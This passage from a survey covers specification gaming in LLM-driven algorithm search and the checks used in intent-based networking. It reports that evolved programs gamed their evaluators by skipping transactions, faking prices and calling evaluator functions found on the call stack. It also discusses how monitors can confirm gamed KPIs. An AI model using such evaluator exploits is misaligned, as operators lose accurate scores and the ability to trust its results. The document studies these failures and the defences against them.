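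In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used this exploit, and more than a third of all candidates scored at its level. The exploit spread because the search uses high-scoring programs as starting points for new ones. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) found that new programs also become more alike as a run goes on, which gives an early exploit an advantage over later, legitimate ideas. But with one of the three search methods, all 40 winning programs scheduled every transaction.

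Oved and colleagues limited the audit to about six reruns per run, instead of 200, by rerunning a program only when it would have taken the lead. They point out that even these would have been unnecessary if the evaluator had recorded how many transactions each program scheduled.

Rerunning a program doesn't always expose an exploit. In Cloudcast, Oved and colleagues found plans that delivered all the data but were billed at a fraction of their true cost. The simulator took prices from the submitted plan instead of the original network data, so a program could lower its bill by submitting lower prices. Every rerun produced the same false bill. The researchers could catch the exploit only by comparing the network described in the plan with the real one. It affected the results less than the scheduling exploit did. Removing one such program reduced a search method's advantage over independent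 attempts from 8% to 5%.

### Programs that looked for the evaluator

Sakarvadia and colleagues found yet another exploit in Cloudcast, this time in programs by Gemini 3.5 Flash. They gave each program a score of

score = 1 ÷ (1 + cost in dollars)

The best genuine programs scored about 0.01, which corresponds to a cost of $99. Some programs scored above 0.015, or a cost of less than about $66. Sakarvadia and colleagues read the code and found that programs were using the evaluator to choose their answers.

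The evaluator had called the candidate program, so the evaluator's functions were on the call stack, the list of functions waiting for another function to return a result. One program searched this list for functions with names containing "sim", "eval" or "runner". It then tried to use them to score several possible plans itself and submit the best one.

Picking a plan by consulting the evaluator is a less obvious failure than skipping data, because the plan could still be valid. But the task was to design an algorithm that works from the network information provided. In real use there would be no evaluator to consult, so the program would lose the advantage that earned its score. It is unclear why choosing among valid plans would bring the cost so far below the best genuine result. Some of these programs may also have used a second loophole, such as the one in the pricing.

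Sakarvadia and colleagues dealt with the problem by discarding all Cloudcast programs that scored above 0.015. This filter is easy to apply, but it would reject a real breakthrough. It would also miss a program that used the evaluator and scored only 0.012. They could set the threshold only because they had inspected programs by hand and knew roughly what genuine ones scored.

Researchers have found at least three exploits in Cloudcast: skipping data, submitting false prices and calling the evaluator. A check that all the data arrives would stop only the first.

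### Automated review

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, describes an AI critique agent that checks the problem set-up against a list of common loopholes before a search begins. The agent caught many of them, but exploits still often emerged during the search. One user reported that the system had defined its own list type and changed what "length" meant for it.

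Another approach is to review each program as the search produces it. In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) had a second AI agent read each candidate and judge whether it solved the problem or exploited the scoring. The search excluded any program the agent flagged. Their task was a geometry problem, fitting 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best sums are about 2.636.

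The reviewer flagged 7.8% of the programs written by GPT-5.2-Codex, and 16.6% when the model could look up earlier attempts. It flagged none of those written by the smaller GPT-5.1-Codex-mini. Without a reviewer, the larger model's runs recorded impossible scores above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues conclude that more capable models produce more exploits, but two models on one task are weak evidence for a trend. The smaller model also did the reviewing, so it may have missed some exploits. However, its own runs produced no impossible scores even without a reviewer, which suggests that it did exploit the scoring less.

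The reviewer's benefit is also uncertain. When Ishibashi and colleagues discarded scores above 3, runs without a reviewer did at least as well as runs with one in every comparison. Reviewing leaves less of the computing budget for the search. But a cut-off works here because people know roughly how large the sum of the radii can be. An operator looking for a better routing algorithm usually has no such figure, so a reviewer that reads the code may be more useful there.

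### Overfitting and unmeasured costs

Cheng and colleagues treat overfitting separately from gaming. An overfitted program does its job properly on every test workload but fails on others. The scheduler that placed 3 of 300 transactions, by contrast, failed on the test workload itself, and anyone who looked at its output could have seen this. Against overfitting, Cheng and colleagues recommend varied tests, workloads that the search never sees, and a penalty for long programs, which discourages code written for particular test cases. More workloads would not have stopped the scheduling exploit if the evaluator still ignored missing transactions.

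Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AICHILLES*, looked for hidden weaknesses in 30 evolved programs produced by three search systems and two language models on five tasks. Their tool generates valid workloads, runs both the evolved program and the human-written original on them, and looks for cases where the evolved program does worse. It found 49 distinct weaknesses. In 25, the evolved program took much longer to run, and in 11 it used much more memory. In 7 it crashed or returned an invalid result on a workload the original could handle, and in 6 it produced a worse solution.

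One of the crashes is a clear case of overfitting. The original load balancer for experts assigned extra copies one at a time, each to the expert with the highest load per copy. An evolved version saved time by choosing 20 experts at once. This worked on the test workloads, but when there were only 8 experts, the program ran past the end of its list and crashed. The shortcut could also produce a poor balance without crashing, because each new copy can change which expert has the highest load per copy.

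Many of the run-time and memory weaknesses are harder to classify. The original transaction scheduler sampled a few of the remaining transactions at each step and took the best one. An evolved version ran several elaborate searches in turn and stored every partial schedule it tried. The score measured how good the order was but not the time and memory needed to find it. Zhou and colleagues note that a scheduler that spends seconds looking for a slightly better order can delay transactions that should take milliseconds. If that happens on the test workloads, the problem resembles the earlier example in which the delay target left out battery drain, and a better objective would fix it. If the program slows down only on workloads larger than those in the tests, the tests are too narrow.

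### What happened to the gains

Zhou and colleagues then tried to prevent these weaknesses in one of the search systems, AdaEvolve, with Claude Opus 4.6 as the language model. They first added a warning about all four types of weakness to the prompt. In a separate experiment, they ran their tool on each new program during the search. If the tool found a workload on which the program did worse than the original, the program got a score of −100, and the language model received the workload as feedback.

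The table gives the scores for all five tasks. The one not yet described is to reorder the rows and columns of a data table so that a language model can reuse more of its earlier computation when it reads them.

| Task | Original program | Evolved | With warnings | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | 21.89 | 26.25 | 24.22 | 21.89 |
| Transaction scheduling | 2,725 | 4,081 | 3,185 | 2,832 |
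| Load balancing for experts | 0.126 | 0.141 | 0.137 | 0.153 |
| Table reordering | 0.692 | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.712 |
| Cloudcast (cost, so lower is better) | 626.2 | 627.1 | 627.1 | 627.1 |

Despite the warnings, the tool still found at least one weakness in every task. With penalties, it found none in the final programs, but Zhou and colleagues report that the gain fell from 19% to zero in Prism and from 49% to 3.9% in transaction scheduling. The load balancer's score rose, however, so robustness does not always reduce performance.

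The lost gains may still have had value, because a program gets −100 for a single bad workload even if it beats the original on all the others. An operator who schedules only small batches of transactions might reasonably prefer the faster order, even though scheduling is slow on large batches. The original program could also take over for workloads that the new one handles badly. However, a program that passes may still have weaknesses that the tool missed.

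### Genuine improvements and the limits of simulators

The method has also produced better algorithms. For the load balancer, Cheng and colleagues report a program that rearranges experts in 1.51 milliseconds, compared with 19.5 for a private implementation from a leading AI company, while balancing the load equally well. Engineers can see why it is faster by reading the code, which replaces a slow step-by-step loop with a fixed zigzag pattern that spreads busy and quiet experts across the GPUs.

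In another task, a program must finish computing jobs on time using cheap cloud machines that the provider may withdraw at any moment. The published method uses a cheap machine whenever one is available, even if it will probably be withdrawn before doing much work. The evolved program tracks how long these machines tend to last and sometimes waits for a better one. It saved about 6% more than the published method on average while meeting every deadline.

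The networking results include a program that corrects faulty traffic counters, using the fact that traffic entering a point in the network must leave it. Its repairs scored 11.8% higher than those of the published method. Another program, which manages congestion in a data centre, cut queue lengths by 49% with similar throughput.

On Cloudcast, by contrast, none of the genuine programs improved on the published method, so an apparent saving of 90% was a strong reason to look for an exploit.

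Most of this evidence comes from simulators, some of them very simple. The simulator for balancing experts has 168 lines of code, and the one for transactions assumes that every operation takes the same time. In *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure*, Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) warn that a program that scores well in a simulator can still break requirements or cost more in real use. They also find that the size of reported gains in scheduling and similar tasks depends on whether researchers measured them in a simulator, on a real cluster or in production. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing in stages, starting with approximations that take little compute, then moving to more detailed simulators and finally the real system.

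Real equipment would expose some of the exploits immediately. A GPU with too many models on it runs out of memory even if the program has deleted the limit, and a cloud company bills at its own prices, not those in the customer's program. Skipped data could be harder to notice. The transfer would finish early and cost less than expected, and the loss might be discovered only when someone at the destination needed the missing data.

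## Checking an intent before it is carried out

Intent validation checks, before anything in the network changes, whether the formal version of an intent matches what the operator meant and whether the network can carry it out safely. According to RCR Wireless News' *Ericsson and Telstra put intent and knowledge at the center* (2026), the equipment maker Ericsson and the Australian operator Telstra are working towards intent-based systems that can plan, validate and execute network changes safely, in place of workflows that people define. People can test the steps of such a workflow in advance, but an intent-based system may produce a plan that no engineer has seen, so validation has to handle plans nobody anticipated.

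*Uncertainty Signals for Network Intent Translation* (2026) lists the limits of the usual checks: syntax checks cover only form, simulation needs a model of the network, and manual review is slow. The study examines whether a language model's uncertainty about its own output can identify the riskiest translations, so that reviewers could start with those. That uncertainty might still be low for a delay target that omits refused calls.

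### Reading the intent back to the operator

The earliest check is to show the operator how the software interpreted the request. Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2021) describe Lumi, a chatbot for managing campus networks, in *Hey, Lumi! Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Network Management*. Lumi picks out the important words in each request and assembles them into a short statement in Nile, a formal language that reads almost like English. It shows the operator this statement and changes the network only if the operator confirms that it is right. Operators only need to read Nile, which is easier than writing it.

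In one example, the operator asks Lumi to inspect traffic for students in the dorms. The resulting statement includes the students but not the dorms. The operator rejects it, names the missing word and explains that it is a location, and Lumi adds the correction to its training data. If a request lacks something that Nile requires, such as where to put a new firewall, Lumi asks for it.

Jacobs and colleagues had 26 people try five tasks with Lumi, such as setting a data quota for students in dorms, and 23 of them completed at least four. Participants confirmed 89.5% of Lumi's statements immediately and another 5.7% after correcting them, but still rejected the remaining 4.8%. Lumi had particular trouble with time ranges such as 4pm to 7pm.

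The confirmation rate measures how often participants agreed with a statement, and Jacobs and colleagues do not report how many confirmed statements were wrong. Most were probably right, since completing a task required the correct details. But the tasks told participants what to ask for, so they could check each statement against a definite request, which is harder for an operator with a vaguer goal.

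For match night, the statement might read, "In these twelve cells, from 18:00 to 23:00, deliver 95% of video-call packets within 100 milliseconds." This is accurate, but it doesn't show that the controller may refuse calls. Listing the blank fields and default values too would help. Seeing "No minimum number of callers" might prompt the operator to set one, although operators may skim a long list of blanks.

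### Showing the operator a case where two readings differ

An operator who can't choose between two rules can often say what should happen in a particular case. Mondal, Bjorner and colleagues (2025) use this idea in Clarify, a prototype described in *LLM-Based Config Synthesis requires Disambiguation*. Clarify helps operators add rules to access control lists, which determine the packets a router lets through, and to similar lists for routes. A router reads such a list from the top and applies the first rule that matches (*Automating Conflict-Aware ACL Configurations*, 2025), so a rule's position matters as well as its wording.

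Suppose a rule in a stadium's list blocks the guest Wi-Fi from reaching the ticketing servers, and the operator asks to let staff phones reach those servers. A language model writes the new rule correctly, but a staff phone on the guest Wi-Fi matches both rules. It gets through only if the new rule is above the old one. Even a better language model couldn't deduce from the request alone which order the operator wants.

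In Clarify, a language model writes the new rule separately from the existing ones, along with a short formal description of what the rule should do. The operator reviews the description, and a program checks the rule against it. Another program, which doesn't use a language model, then looks for a case that the router would handle differently depending on where the new rule is placed among the existing ones. It shows the operator the case and both outcomes, and the operator picks the outcome they want. In the full method, each answer eliminates about half of the remaining positions. If the new rule overlaps with 100 existing rules, there are 101 possible positions, and seven questions are enough because 2⁷ = 128.

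The prototype can only put a rule at the top or bottom of a list, and Mondal and colleagues call it a toy demonstration. They tested it on an invented network, where configuring three routers took 17 questions. But the problem it addresses is common. Of 237 access control lists from a large cloud provider, 69 contained overlapping rules with different actions, and 48 of those had more than 20 such overlaps. In a campus network with 11,088 lists, about 18.6% had conflicting overlaps, not counting pairs in which one rule was a narrower case of the other.

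The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends asking a few such questions and recording the answers with the intent before the software generates any changes. It also finds that existing studies do not establish that unrestricted autonomous configuration works in production networks.

This check can reveal only differences between the readings it compares, so it misses any omission they share. The same idea could help to find gaps in a target if a program searched for two plans that both meet the delay target but differ greatly on some other measurement. On match night, it might find one plan that connects everyone and another that refuses half the crowd, which would show the operator that the target needed a limit on refusals. Mondal and colleagues expect their approach to be useful in other settings but did not test this one. The program would need a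 simulator that predicts refused calls, and someone would have to include refused calls among the measurements to compare.

### Proving a property for every packet

Formal verification takes a configuration and a property that the network should have, and produces either a proof that the property holds or a counterexample. The proof covers every possible packet, not just the ones sent in a test.

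The method is feasible because routers treat many packets alike. *Network Change Validation with Relational NetKAT* (Xu, Kincaid and colleagues, 2026) gives a forwarding table for a switch A, connected to switches B and C. A sends packets addressed to 1.0.0.0 to B, sends packets addressed to 1.0.0.1 to C, and drops everything else. Suppose B forwards everything it receives to C, and the operator wants only packets for 1.0.0.1 to get from A to C. There are about 4.3 billion possible addresses, but the verifier needs to consider only three classes: 1.0.0.0, 1.0.0.1, and all the others.

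| Destination | What A does | What B does | Reaches C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0.0.0 | Sends it to B | Sends it to C | Yes |
| 1.0.0.1 | Sends it to C | Never receives it | Yes |
| Any other | Drops it | Never receives it | No |

The property fails, and the counterexample is a packet for 1.0.0.0 that travels from A through B to C. An engineer who looked only at A's table could easily miss this, because that table sends the packet somewhere else.

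Verifiers can also check what happens when equipment fails. If the link between A and C breaks, packets for 1.0.0.1 no longer arrive, because A's table has no other route for them. Real routers often work out new routes after a failure, so the verifier has to repeat much of its analysis for each case. A network with 1,000 links has 1,000 possible single-link failures and 499,500 possible pairs.

Batfish is a widely used tool for this kind of analysis. It reads the routers' configuration files, computes the forwarding tables they would produce, and uses them to determine where packets can go. Clarify uses Batfish to check new rules and to find the cases to show the operator. Microsoft, Amazon and Google use verification tools on their networks.

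This kind of verification is well suited to checking properties such as whether emergency calls can reach the right centre or whether guests can reach a payment server. It would catch a controller that improved its score by cutting off traffic that one of these properties protects. It usually can't prove that 95% of video packets will arrive within 100 milliseconds, because that depends on radio conditions and how many people are calling.

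### When the specification is wrong

The main objection to verification is that it proves a network meets its specification, not that the specification is right. *Explainable Network Verification via Localized Subspecification* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a rule against announcing the private address block 10.0.0.0/16 to other networks. A filter that blocks exactly these addresses passes verification, but so does one that blocks 10.0.0.0/8, which is 256 times as large and includes addresses the network legitimately uses. A filter that blocked every announcement would also pass, even though it would cut the network off from the outside.

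The verifier would not penalise an optimiser for choosing one of the damaging filters. Requiring a proof can even make the problem harder to notice, because engineers may trust a verified configuration more.

One response is to measure coverage, which is how much of the configuration the specification constrains. For each line, Zhang and colleagues' tool SpecLens finds the values that would preserve a verified property if all other lines stayed the same. For the filter, it would show that any block covering 10.0.0.0/16 is enough, so the larger one is stricter than necessary. Many lines could take any value without affecting the property. In the configuration of Internet2, a US research network, only about 2% of locations mattered to a given property.

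Zhang and colleagues present this as a way to explain configurations. In a study with 15 professional operators and 8 graduate students, the explanations raised accuracy by 52% and cut the time taken by 23%. Operators could also measure coverage by combining the results for all the properties they verify and looking for lines that no property constrains. An optimiser could change any one of those lines without failing verification.

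High coverage would not prove that the specification is complete, however. On match night the delay target depends on the connection limit, so a coverage measure would count that setting as covered, even though the target pushes it in the wrong direction by favouring a low limit. A list of the settings that affect the target could still help, because an operator who saw the connection limit on it might ask why it was there.

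Another approach is to infer specifications from what the network already does. Software can analyse a working configuration and propose properties, for example that the alarm centre stays reachable when any one link fails. This can reveal requirements that everyone relied on but nobody wrote down. But a network's current behaviour also includes mistakes and coincidences, so someone has to decide which properties to keep.

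### Stating what must stay the same

Another way to answer the objection is to use frame conditions, which make "no change" the default. The operator describes the intended change, and the verifier treats any other difference between the old and new networks as an error.

*Relational Network Verification* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes a change at Alibaba Cloud that shows why this helps. Engineers wanted traffic from region A to region D to stop passing through region B, without affecting any other traffic. Their first attempt did nothing, because an old setting in region B made routers prefer the existing route. The second moved the traffic, but a typing error diverted other traffic as well. The third corrected the error, but the engineers then noticed that the moved traffic still passed through some routers in region B because of an old mistake in the link costs. The fourth attempt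 worked, three weeks after they began.

The engineers already had a verifier, but it checked only the new configuration, against long-standing rules such as never blocking a certain kind of traffic. To catch the diverted traffic with that tool, they would have had to write down the correct paths for about a million classes of traffic. With Rela, the language that Xu and colleagues developed, the main part of the specification takes three lines. Here it is in slightly simplified form:

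```
spec move   := { a1.*d1 : any(a1a2a3d1); }
spec rest   := { .* : preserve; }
spec change := move >> rest
```

The first line covers traffic from router group A1 to group D1 by any route, and requires it to go through A2 and A3. The second line is the frame condition. The pattern `.*` matches every path, and `preserve` requires the paths to stay as they were. The symbol `>>` applies the second line to everything the first does not cover, so the engineers don't have to know what the other traffic is or where it goes.

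Software simulates the network before and after the change, and Rela compares the paths each class of traffic takes. Rela lists every violation and the part of the specification it breaks. When Xu and colleagues ran Rela on the engineers' second attempt, it reported both errors at once, which would have spared the engineers the third attempt.

The frame condition also raised false alarms. On the first attempt, Rela reported 17 unexpected differences, all either harmless or caused by simulator faults. Xu and colleagues added a clause to permit them. Engineers can reuse such a clause for later changes, but every exception weakens the frame condition, and a later change could do harm through a difference the clause allows.

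Xu and colleagues then wrote specifications for all the changes that Alibaba's technical committee reviewed as complex and high-risk between June 2023 and January 2024. Rela could fully express the intended changes to traffic paths in 97% of cases, and 93% needed fewer than ten basic statements. Half needed only the frame condition, because the engineers were changing something internal and expected every path to stay the same. Checking that condition took 93 seconds, and four in five changes took less than 20 minutes to check, not counting the simulation.

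Alibaba has since made Rela part of Hoyan, the system that checks changes to its backbone. *New Evolution of Hoyan* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports that Hoyan handles on the order of 100 requests a week and prevents on the order of ten incidents a year. Hoyan helped reduce the share of network incidents caused by misconfiguration from 56% to 5%. If the number of other incidents stayed the same, there are now about two misconfiguration incidents for every 56 before. Rela accounts for only part of this reduction, because Hoyan had been in use since 2018 and had already prevented many incidents with simpler checks.

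These results are the best evidence that frame conditions work on a large network. They work there partly because "everything else" is defined precisely as the path of every class of traffic. But paths are only a proxy for what the engineers care about. If the traffic that moves to A2 and A3 fills those links, other customers there will get slower service even though their paths have not changed. Hoyan can check separately that no link will be overloaded, but neither check covers a phone's battery or the number of refused calls.

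Measurements such as delay and dropped calls also vary from night to night even when nobody has changed anything, so a frame condition for them needs a tolerance. A check that takes 93 seconds is quick for a planned change but far too slow to run before each action of a loop that acts every 100 milliseconds. Engineers could instead check the range of settings such a loop may use, as long as they check combinations as well as single settings.

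### Feasibility and conflicts with other intents

A change can be correct by itself and still interfere with an intent already in force. In *Establishing Trust for Using Natural Language for Intent-Based Networking*, Jacobs, Pfitscher and colleagues (2025) added a check for this to Lumi. The check compares each new intent with existing ones and warns the operator if no network state could satisfy both.

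In one example, Lumi is already inspecting traffic for the dorm when the operator asks it to block UDP, a method of sending data that many video calls use, for the servers. The requests concern different parts of the campus, but their traffic shares some links, so the new rule would also block UDP traffic for the dorm. The software checks for signs of conflict such as shared paths, overlapping times, opposite actions, and different names for the same thing. A machine-learning model then uses these signs together to predict whether the requests conflict.

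The researchers trained the model on 10,000 artificial pairs of intents. In testing, about 89% of the conflicts it reported were real, and it found about 89% of the conflicts present. They then examined 213 pairs of real policies, each pair from a single university's websites, and found nine pairs in conflict. The model did well on these pairs but less well on a larger set that combined policies from different universities, especially when the policies concerned service quality or opposite actions.

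A conflict check gives some protection against gaming, because each intent in force limits what the software can sacrifice to fulfil another. If the operator has already guaranteed capacity for alarm systems, the check can stop a new intent for video calls from taking it. But if nobody wrote an intent for the alarms because everyone took them for granted, the check will find no conflict.

A feasibility check can also approve a target that the controller can meet only through a loophole. Suppose the stadium's cells can deliver 95% of video packets on time with half the crowd connected, but not with the whole crowd. If the check allows for every setting the controller may use, including the connection limit, it will correctly report that the target is achievable, even though the controller would have to refuse connections to achieve it. The check would be more useful if it also reported the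 plan that meets the target and the plan's predicted effects, so that the operator could see how many callers the network would refuse.

### Trials in a simulated copy and in a few cells

A digital twin is a simulated copy of a particular network, kept up to date with data from the real one. An operator can try a plan on the twin first to see its predicted effects. The campus network operators who discussed Lumi with its developers wanted something similar, and Jacobs and colleagues suggest a mirrored test environment to build trust.

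A trial can reveal gaming if it reports measurements that the objective leaves out. For match night, the digital twin could report delay alongside refused calls, dropped calls and the load on neighbouring cells. This works only if the twin models them accurately. A twin in which every phone connects will predict low delay and no refusals whatever the controller does.

Keeping a network simulator accurate takes a lot of work. Every day, Hoyan simulates Alibaba's network of more than 2,000 routers and compares the predicted routes and traffic loads with measurements from the real network. These comparisons have exposed nine types of problem, as well as 16 previously unknown ways in which one vendor's equipment behaves differently from another's. Yuan and colleagues still need experts to trace many errors to their causes.

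Engineers should also test a controller outside the simulator it was trained in. If the controller has learned to exploit an error in that simulator, a trial there will repeat the error and confirm the false result, just as rerunning the Cloudcast programs repeated their false bills.

After the simulation, the operator can apply the change to a small part of the real network, compare the results with an unchanged part, and restore the old settings if something goes wrong. Engineers call this a canary release, and Hossain and Aljoby include it among the controls that language-model configuration needs in addition to format and conflict checks. *A Composition Framework for Change Management* (Mahimkar, Andrade and colleagues, 2021) describes CORNET, a system that a large service provider had used for three years to plan network changes and verify their impact.

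A canary release exposes the plan to real phones and real traffic, so it can reveal effects that no simulator included, but the operator still has to measure them. If the operator restores the old settings only when delay exceeds its target, a controller that meets the target by refusing calls will never trigger that restoration.

Small trials also produce weak evidence. Suppose a new setting raises the share of dropped calls from 1% to 1.5%. With 1,000 calls each in the trial and comparison cells, the operator would expect 15 drops against 10, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 20,000 calls in each group, the expected figures are 300 and 200, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation. By then, though, the setting would have caused about 100 extra dropped calls, which restoring the old value could not undo.

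The choice of comparison cells can also distort the result. If the controller lowers the connection limit in two of the stadium's twelve cells and the other ten serve as the comparison, some of the phones refused by the two will connect to the ten. Delay then falls in the trial cells and rises in the comparison cells, so the change looks better than it is. When the operator extends the change to all twelve, those phones have no other cell to connect to. Comparing the trial cells with cells at another stadium would avoid some of this distortion, but the operator would still need to count the refused calls.

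## Checking compliance while the loop runs

Once a change has passed its trial and applies to the whole network, the operator relies on intent assurance to show whether the network still complies with the intent.

### From a measurement to a correction

Clemm and colleagues want the software to compare the network's behaviour with a "single source of truth", the set of intent statements the system has already validated. Their RFC lists the kinds of data to collect, such as events, unusual performance and service levels, but whoever builds the system chooses the KPIs.

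*IntentContinuum* (Akbari, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) describes a complete loop in which a language model chooses the corrections. The loop manages a four-part image-processing application on a small group of machines. Kubernetes, a widely used program for running and scaling software, starts and places the parts. The intent is a response time between 1 and 3 seconds. The upper limit protects users from slow responses, and the lower limit keeps the operator from paying for more computing power than the application needs.

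The monitor smooths the response time so that one slow request does not set off a correction:

new average = 0.98 × old average + 0.02 × latest response time

If response times jump from 2 seconds to 6, the average passes 3 seconds after 15 requests. The software then collects the processor and memory use of each machine and the traffic on each link, and sends these figures to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which diagnoses the cause. The model can move a part of the application to another machine, change the number of copies or the resources each copy gets, or reroute traffic. The software applies the correction and pauses monitoring for a minute while the system settles.

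Akbari and colleagues tested the loop for 15 minutes while the number of simulated users varied between 5 and 20. They compared it with the standard Kubernetes autoscaler, which adds copies when average processor use passes a threshold. The processor figures below are totals for the four parts.

| Controller | Seconds out of range | Reported satisfaction | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntentContinuum | 143 | 85% | 1.78 |
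| Autoscaler, 70% threshold | 509 | 43% | 1.40 |
| Autoscaler, 60% threshold | 184 | 79.5% | 2.34 |
| Autoscaler, 50% threshold | 157 | 82.5% | 2.88 |

This result comes from one run with one intent, though Chauhan and Pendyala cite it as "85% intent satisfaction", which could suggest that the system fulfilled 85 intents out of 100. The percentages match the share of the 900 seconds in which the smoothed response time was within range. IntentContinuum was within range for 14 seconds longer than the best autoscaler setting, too little to mean much in a single run. The saving in computing power is more convincing, since that autoscaler setting used about 60% more.

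The same smoothed average is used to trigger corrections and to score them, so the score misses the same problems the trigger misses. If one request in twenty takes 15 seconds and the rest take 1.5, the average is about 2.2 seconds and the intent counts as satisfied.

Scoring a controller by the share of time it meets its target also hides how far it falls short the rest of the time. In *From Intents to Actions* (2026), a simulated radio controller exceeded its target of 99.99% reliability during 94% of a two-minute run. If it had lost 1% of packets in the other seven seconds, total losses over the run would have been at least six times what the target allows.

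### Detecting intent drift

According to Clemm and colleagues, intent drift can begin with a lower-level change that someone makes for another reason, such as a software update that resets the capacity reserved for video calls. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) points out that separately written intents can also interfere with each other through shared resources.

The simplest detector raises an alarm when a KPI crosses a threshold, but by then users may already have noticed a problem. Another method measures how far the current KPIs, taken together, are from a healthy set of values. *LEAD-Drift* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) instead trains a small neural network to predict whether a failure will follow within a set time, using processor use, memory use, service response and four other inputs. The network learns from past data in which each minute is labelled according to whether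 a failure followed within that time.

The data came from a program that simulates a service for collecting network measurements. About once a simulated day, the program inserted a failure that built up gradually, with processor use rising while memory use fell. It also inserted harmless busy periods to provoke false alarms. LEAD-Drift predicted every failure, on average 53.6 minutes ahead, with 0.81 false alarms a day. It gave 7.3 minutes more warning than the distance method. Compared with a weighted sum of KPIs, it raised 80% fewer false alarms but gave 3.4 minutes less warning.

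With about one failure and 0.81 false alarms a day, nearly half of all alarms were false. The same program generated both the training and test failures, so the network only had to recognise a pattern it had already seen. Hossain and Aljoby acknowledge that the results describe performance under controlled conditions.

### When the assurance loop itself fails

*Untangling Co-Drift* (Hossain and Aljoby, 2026) starts from the fact that the assurance loop runs on its own network services. A telemetry service collects the measurements, an analytics service interprets them, and an interface (API) passes the resulting commands to the network. If the analytics service runs short of processor time, measurements pile up in the telemetry queue and commands take longer to go through. All three services then look faulty, a pattern Hossain and Aljoby call co-drift. Restarting the telemetry service would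 not help, because the shortage is in the analytics service.

Such a fault can also make a failing network appear compliant. If the queue on match night holds ten minutes of measurements, the compliance check at 20:00 uses the delay measured at 19:50, before most of the crowd started calling. Software that treats old or missing readings as "unknown" would avoid this mistake, but it would also raise more alerts.

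Hossain and Aljoby's system, MILD, estimates each service's risk of failure and, separately, which service is the root cause. They tested it on 200,000 minutes of synthetic data and on two small working systems where they introduced faults. One ran the three services in software containers, and the other placed them across an emulated network with delays and packet loss.

| Result | Synthetic data | Container system | Emulated network |
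|---|---|---|---|
| Failures predicted by MILD | 98.9% | 91.3% | 92.1% |
| Average warning | 100 minutes | 32 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| False alarms per day | 5.0 | 8.2 | 8.3 |
| Root cause identified by MILD | 89.7% | 66.8% | 89.0% |
| Root cause identified by the best other method | 81.0% | 59.2% | 51.8% |
| Failures predicted by the distance method | 78.4% | 11.8% | 5.3% |

The warning times are not directly comparable, because Hossain and Aljoby trained MILD to look 120 minutes ahead on the synthetic data but only 50 and 15 minutes ahead on the other systems. The method in the last row found most failures in the synthetic data but very few in working software, which is a reason for caution about synthetic tests in general. When tuning the thresholds, Hossain and Aljoby set a limit of one false alarm a day for the synthetic data and three a day for the other systems, but false alarms exceeded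 these limits.

MILD depends on past failures that experts have labelled with their root causes. Without training on these labels, its root-cause accuracy on the container system fell from 66.8% to 20.7%, worse than guessing at random among three services. In their paper on self-configuring networks, Hossain and Aljoby say such labelled incidents are scarce, and that real telemetry is often noisy, late or incomplete. MILD's inputs also pass through a monitoring server, so a fault there could leave it without the data it needs to raise an alarm.

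### A controller that undid its own corrections

Chauhan and Pendyala's experiment, in which language models controlled the load balancer HAProxy, also shows how a controller's action can change the measurement it relies on.

When the model took a faulty server out of use, the server received no new requests, so its error rate fell to zero. The prompt told the model to restore traffic gradually once a server's error rate had stayed at zero for several intervals. But the faults were permanent, so a restored server soon produced errors again. In 149 of the 224 runs, the model identified exactly the faulty servers at some point, but in 83 of those it had reversed the decision by the end. In four out of five runs, at least one server went in and out of use.

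Chauhan and Pendyala describe this as the controller second-guessing a correct decision. The instruction probably contributed, because a zero error rate can mean that the server has recovered or that it is idle. Sending test requests would distinguish these cases. If the true error rate were 5%, sixty requests would have about a 95% chance of producing at least one error.

More reasoning did not solve the problem. At its highest reasoning setting, one model took about 18 seconds per decision instead of the planned 10, completed fewer than half of its decisions, and cut errors by 74%, compared with 88% at lower settings. Fixed limits on the model's actions worked more reliably. A separate program allowed at most one server to leave service per step and capped each change in a server's traffic weight, whatever the model proposed. It intervened in only 1.6% of steps, but Chauhan and Pendyala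 credit it with preventing the model from removing several servers at once.

### Why a monitor can confirm a gamed result

If the monitor reads the same KPI that the optimiser is improving, any trick that improves the KPI also improves the compliance report. When the match-night controller refuses calls, the delay figure falls, and the monitor records that the network is meeting its intent by a wider margin.

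A drift detector can have the same problem. Hossain and Aljoby define a network as compliant while its KPIs stay within a certain region, and as drifting when they move towards its edge. Refusing calls moves the delay away from the edge, so by this definition the network is getting healthier. The detector could catch the change if the region also limited refused calls, but someone would have to think of adding that limit beforehand. Neither of their studies tested a case in which the KPIs improved while the service got worse.

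The HAProxy experiment partly tests this argument. The controller read error rates at the load balancer, while a separate program that generated the requests counted the errors users would see. The second count confirmed that errors had fallen, so a shared KPI is not necessarily false. But the slowest responses had become slower, which showed up only in the delay data that Chauhan and Pendyala had withheld from the controller. The fall in errors was a real benefit, so this was a trade-off rather than a clear case of gaming. Ericsson's link-adaptation experiment is closer to gaming, and there too the harm was visible in a measurement that was not part of the reward.

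Separate measurement software is not enough to check compliance. Szilágyi proposes measurement programs that are independent of the control programs and may come from other vendors. Each reports an incident rate, for example the number of bad events divided by all events. This stops a controller from evaluating its own performance, but the system pairs each controller with a measurement program that has the same objective. If the controller's objective leaves out refused calls, the measurement program's probably does too.

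Szilágyi also describes a draft standard that distinguishes an action's efficiency from its impact. An action is efficient if it makes the intended change, and has impact if that change solves the problem. Lowering the connection limit could pass both tests, because fewer phones connect and the delay target is met.

### Measurements that can expose gaming

An operator could place test phones around the stadium that attempt a video call every minute. A refused call would then count as a failure even if the controller's own records omit it. The controller would still affect whether calls succeed, but it could not change which attempts count. However, test calls use capacity, and Hossain and Aljoby warn that active tests are hard to scale and can disturb customers' traffic. The operator would also learn little about service in the car park from ten phones in the stands. If the test results feed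 back into the objective and the controller can identify the test phones, it may learn to give them better service than everyone else.

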